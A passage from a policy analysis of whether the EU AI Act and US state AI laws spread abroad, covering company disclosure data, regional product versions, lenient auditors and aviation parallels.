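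Other parts of the AI Act were not delayed. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, and banks still had to start telling customers when they were using a chatbot (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). The Omnibus also widened restrictions on AI that makes intimate fake images of people without their consent (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*). Raposo considers most of the changes cosmetic and thinks Brussels mainly bought itself time.

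The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply, so companies abroad can only have acted in anticipation of them. The most-quoted evidence that they have is a Thomson Reuters Foundation study. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that the study covered 2,973 companies worldwide and that 47% of those citing the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU.

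The percentage represents few companies. About 390 companies, or 13% of the sample, had a formal framework for governing AI, and about 205 of those (53%) cited the Act. Of these, the 47% based outside the EU are roughly 96 companies, or 3% of the sample, and about a third of them are American.

Hajdari describes these companies as having no legal obligation to follow the Act. But their location doesn't exempt them, because the Act covers any organisation whose AI systems people use in the EU. Many of them may be preparing to obey a law that applies to them. The data, described in Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026), records what companies disclose rather than what their products do. Only 12.4% of the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions.

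In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf warns that people use "Brussels effect" to mean several different things. AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026) lists the four channels Greenleaf has in mind, and the evidence differs for each.

The EU's AI Act claims authority over foreign companies, but AI World cites research showing that European authorities have persistently struggled to enforce their privacy law outside the EU. The Act could face the same problem, especially with companies that have no staff or assets in Europe.

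According to Hajdari, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned themselves with at least parts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to keep access to the European market. This is stronger evidence of voluntary adoption than a mention in a company report, because the code asks for specific work on evaluation and risk. Compliance was thinner where nobody could enforce it. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reports that some companies published only a paragraph or two on their training data in the year before the Commission gained its enforcement powers.

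CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that few countries have followed the EU in regulating AI. Peru has passed two AI laws modelled on the EU's, though analysts doubt that it can enforce them, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar laws. *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?* also predicts that the EU will have limited influence on other governments. Critics consider even this limited influence harmful. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (Bhatti, 2026) argues that poorer countries feel compelled to adopt European rules to keep access to the EU market.

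European requirements could spread through international standards written by the private bodies that Büthe and Mattli studied. Companies might then meet the requirements without reading the EU AI Act. This will probably take years, as the aviation standard for machine learning has.

American state AI laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, after its governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's. New York therefore followed California, as Vogel's theory would suggest, but the two laws set few rules for how a model must behave.

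No public study appears to have shown that the AI Act or a state law changed how a model behaves in, say, Japan. Companies have changed their paperwork and perhaps some of their internal testing. The public institutes in the international network could find out more by comparing the same service in several countries before and after a rule takes effect.

### Whether developers can sell different versions by region

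A strict AI rule in one country will spread to others only if developers find it easier to maintain one version of their product than several. This is usually true of aircraft makers but often not of AI developers. Anthropic already varies safeguards by customer with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and a developer could just as easily vary them by country.

The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies have changed only the services they offer in Europe or have made Europe-specific versions. Companies can also withhold products from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with models that handle images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation, although its complaint was mainly about privacy law.

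Compliance costs are unlikely to drive large developers out of Europe. 송 cites an estimate of €29,300 a year to keep one high-risk system compliant, which is trivial for a company like Google but could matter to a start-up with a few customers. In the calculation above, *K* is small for the largest companies, so the result depends on whether *S* is even smaller.

The answer depends on what the rule covers.

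| What the rule covers | Can a developer vary it by region? | Who is affected by the strictest rule |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, security and risk management before release | Hardly, because the developer does this work once per model | Users everywhere |
| Published safety documents | No, because anyone can read them | Governments and researchers everywhere |
| The training of the underlying model | Seldom, because a second full training run is very expensive | Users everywhere, unless the developer fine-tunes a regional version |
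| Safeguards and tools on a hosted service | Yes, cheaply | Mostly users in the strict jurisdiction |
| Notices that a chatbot is a machine | Yes, cheaply | Mostly users in the strict jurisdiction |

Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts that the Act will have a clear effect worldwide on AI inside products that governments already regulate, but a much smaller effect on other AI. This is plausible, because a manufacturer of lifts or medical devices has the same reasons as Boeing to build one version. However, the Omnibus delays the rules for these products the longest, so nobody can test the prediction until at least 2028.

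One paper that AI World summarises argues that countries copying the EU's AI Act could end up with weaker protection than the EU intends, because the Act relies more on product safety methods than on fundamental rights.

### Where lenient authorities could set the floor for AI

The argument about lenient authorities is stronger for AI than for aircraft, most clearly for models that anyone can download, because a release in one permissive country makes the model available everywhere. The developer of such a model can also choose where to release it more freely than Boeing can choose which authority certifies its aircraft.

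Private auditors could also lower the standard, because the companies in the White House Accord hire their own. If foreign governments accepted any accredited auditor's report, developers could choose the least demanding auditor, and auditors would have a reason to be lenient. Nicolaidis and Shaffer describe how the EU dealt with this problem in the 1990s. It insisted that the US government take responsibility for private American testing laboratories because it doubted their quality. The United States responded by creating a national programme to oversee its testing bodies.

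The EU also has a version of this problem inside its own market. A company whose high-risk system needs an outside check can choose a notified body in any member state, and the certificate is valid in all of them. This meets the first two premises of the argument. The EU tries to keep standards from falling by making each government supervise the bodies it approves, with the Commission and the European courts as a backstop. A group of countries that recognised each other's AI evaluations without such institutions would have much less protection.

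### Conditions that favour each outcome

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Aviation example | Likely AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strictest rule spreads | A valuable market, real enforcement, and a product that is expensive to vary | Improved sensors on the 737 MAX | Testing and security before release |
| The strictest rule stays local | A product or practice that is cheap to vary | EASA's ban on some precision approaches | Safeguards on a hosted chatbot |
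| The first authority's method spreads | No rival method, and adopters keep their own decisions | SORA for drones | Good practice in running evaluations |
| Rival standards persist | Large markets that disagree and do not trust each other's findings | Possibly the C909 in South-East Asia | American and Chinese approvals |
| The most lenient authority sets the floor | Approval in one place opens every market, and applicants choose the place | No clear case for a new airliner | Downloadable models, and auditors chosen by developers |
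| A trusted authority's mistake spreads | Many countries rely on one finding without checking any of it | MCAS | An American finding that ten governments adopt unchanged |

A strict government that wants to protect people beyond its borders should therefore concentrate on work a developer does only once, such as testing a model before release or securing its weights. It can regulate safeguards and notices for its own citizens, but should not expect developers to apply them in other countries. Governments that recognise each other's evaluations can keep minimum standards from falling by choosing each model's evaluator themselves and naming the official who is accountable for the result.
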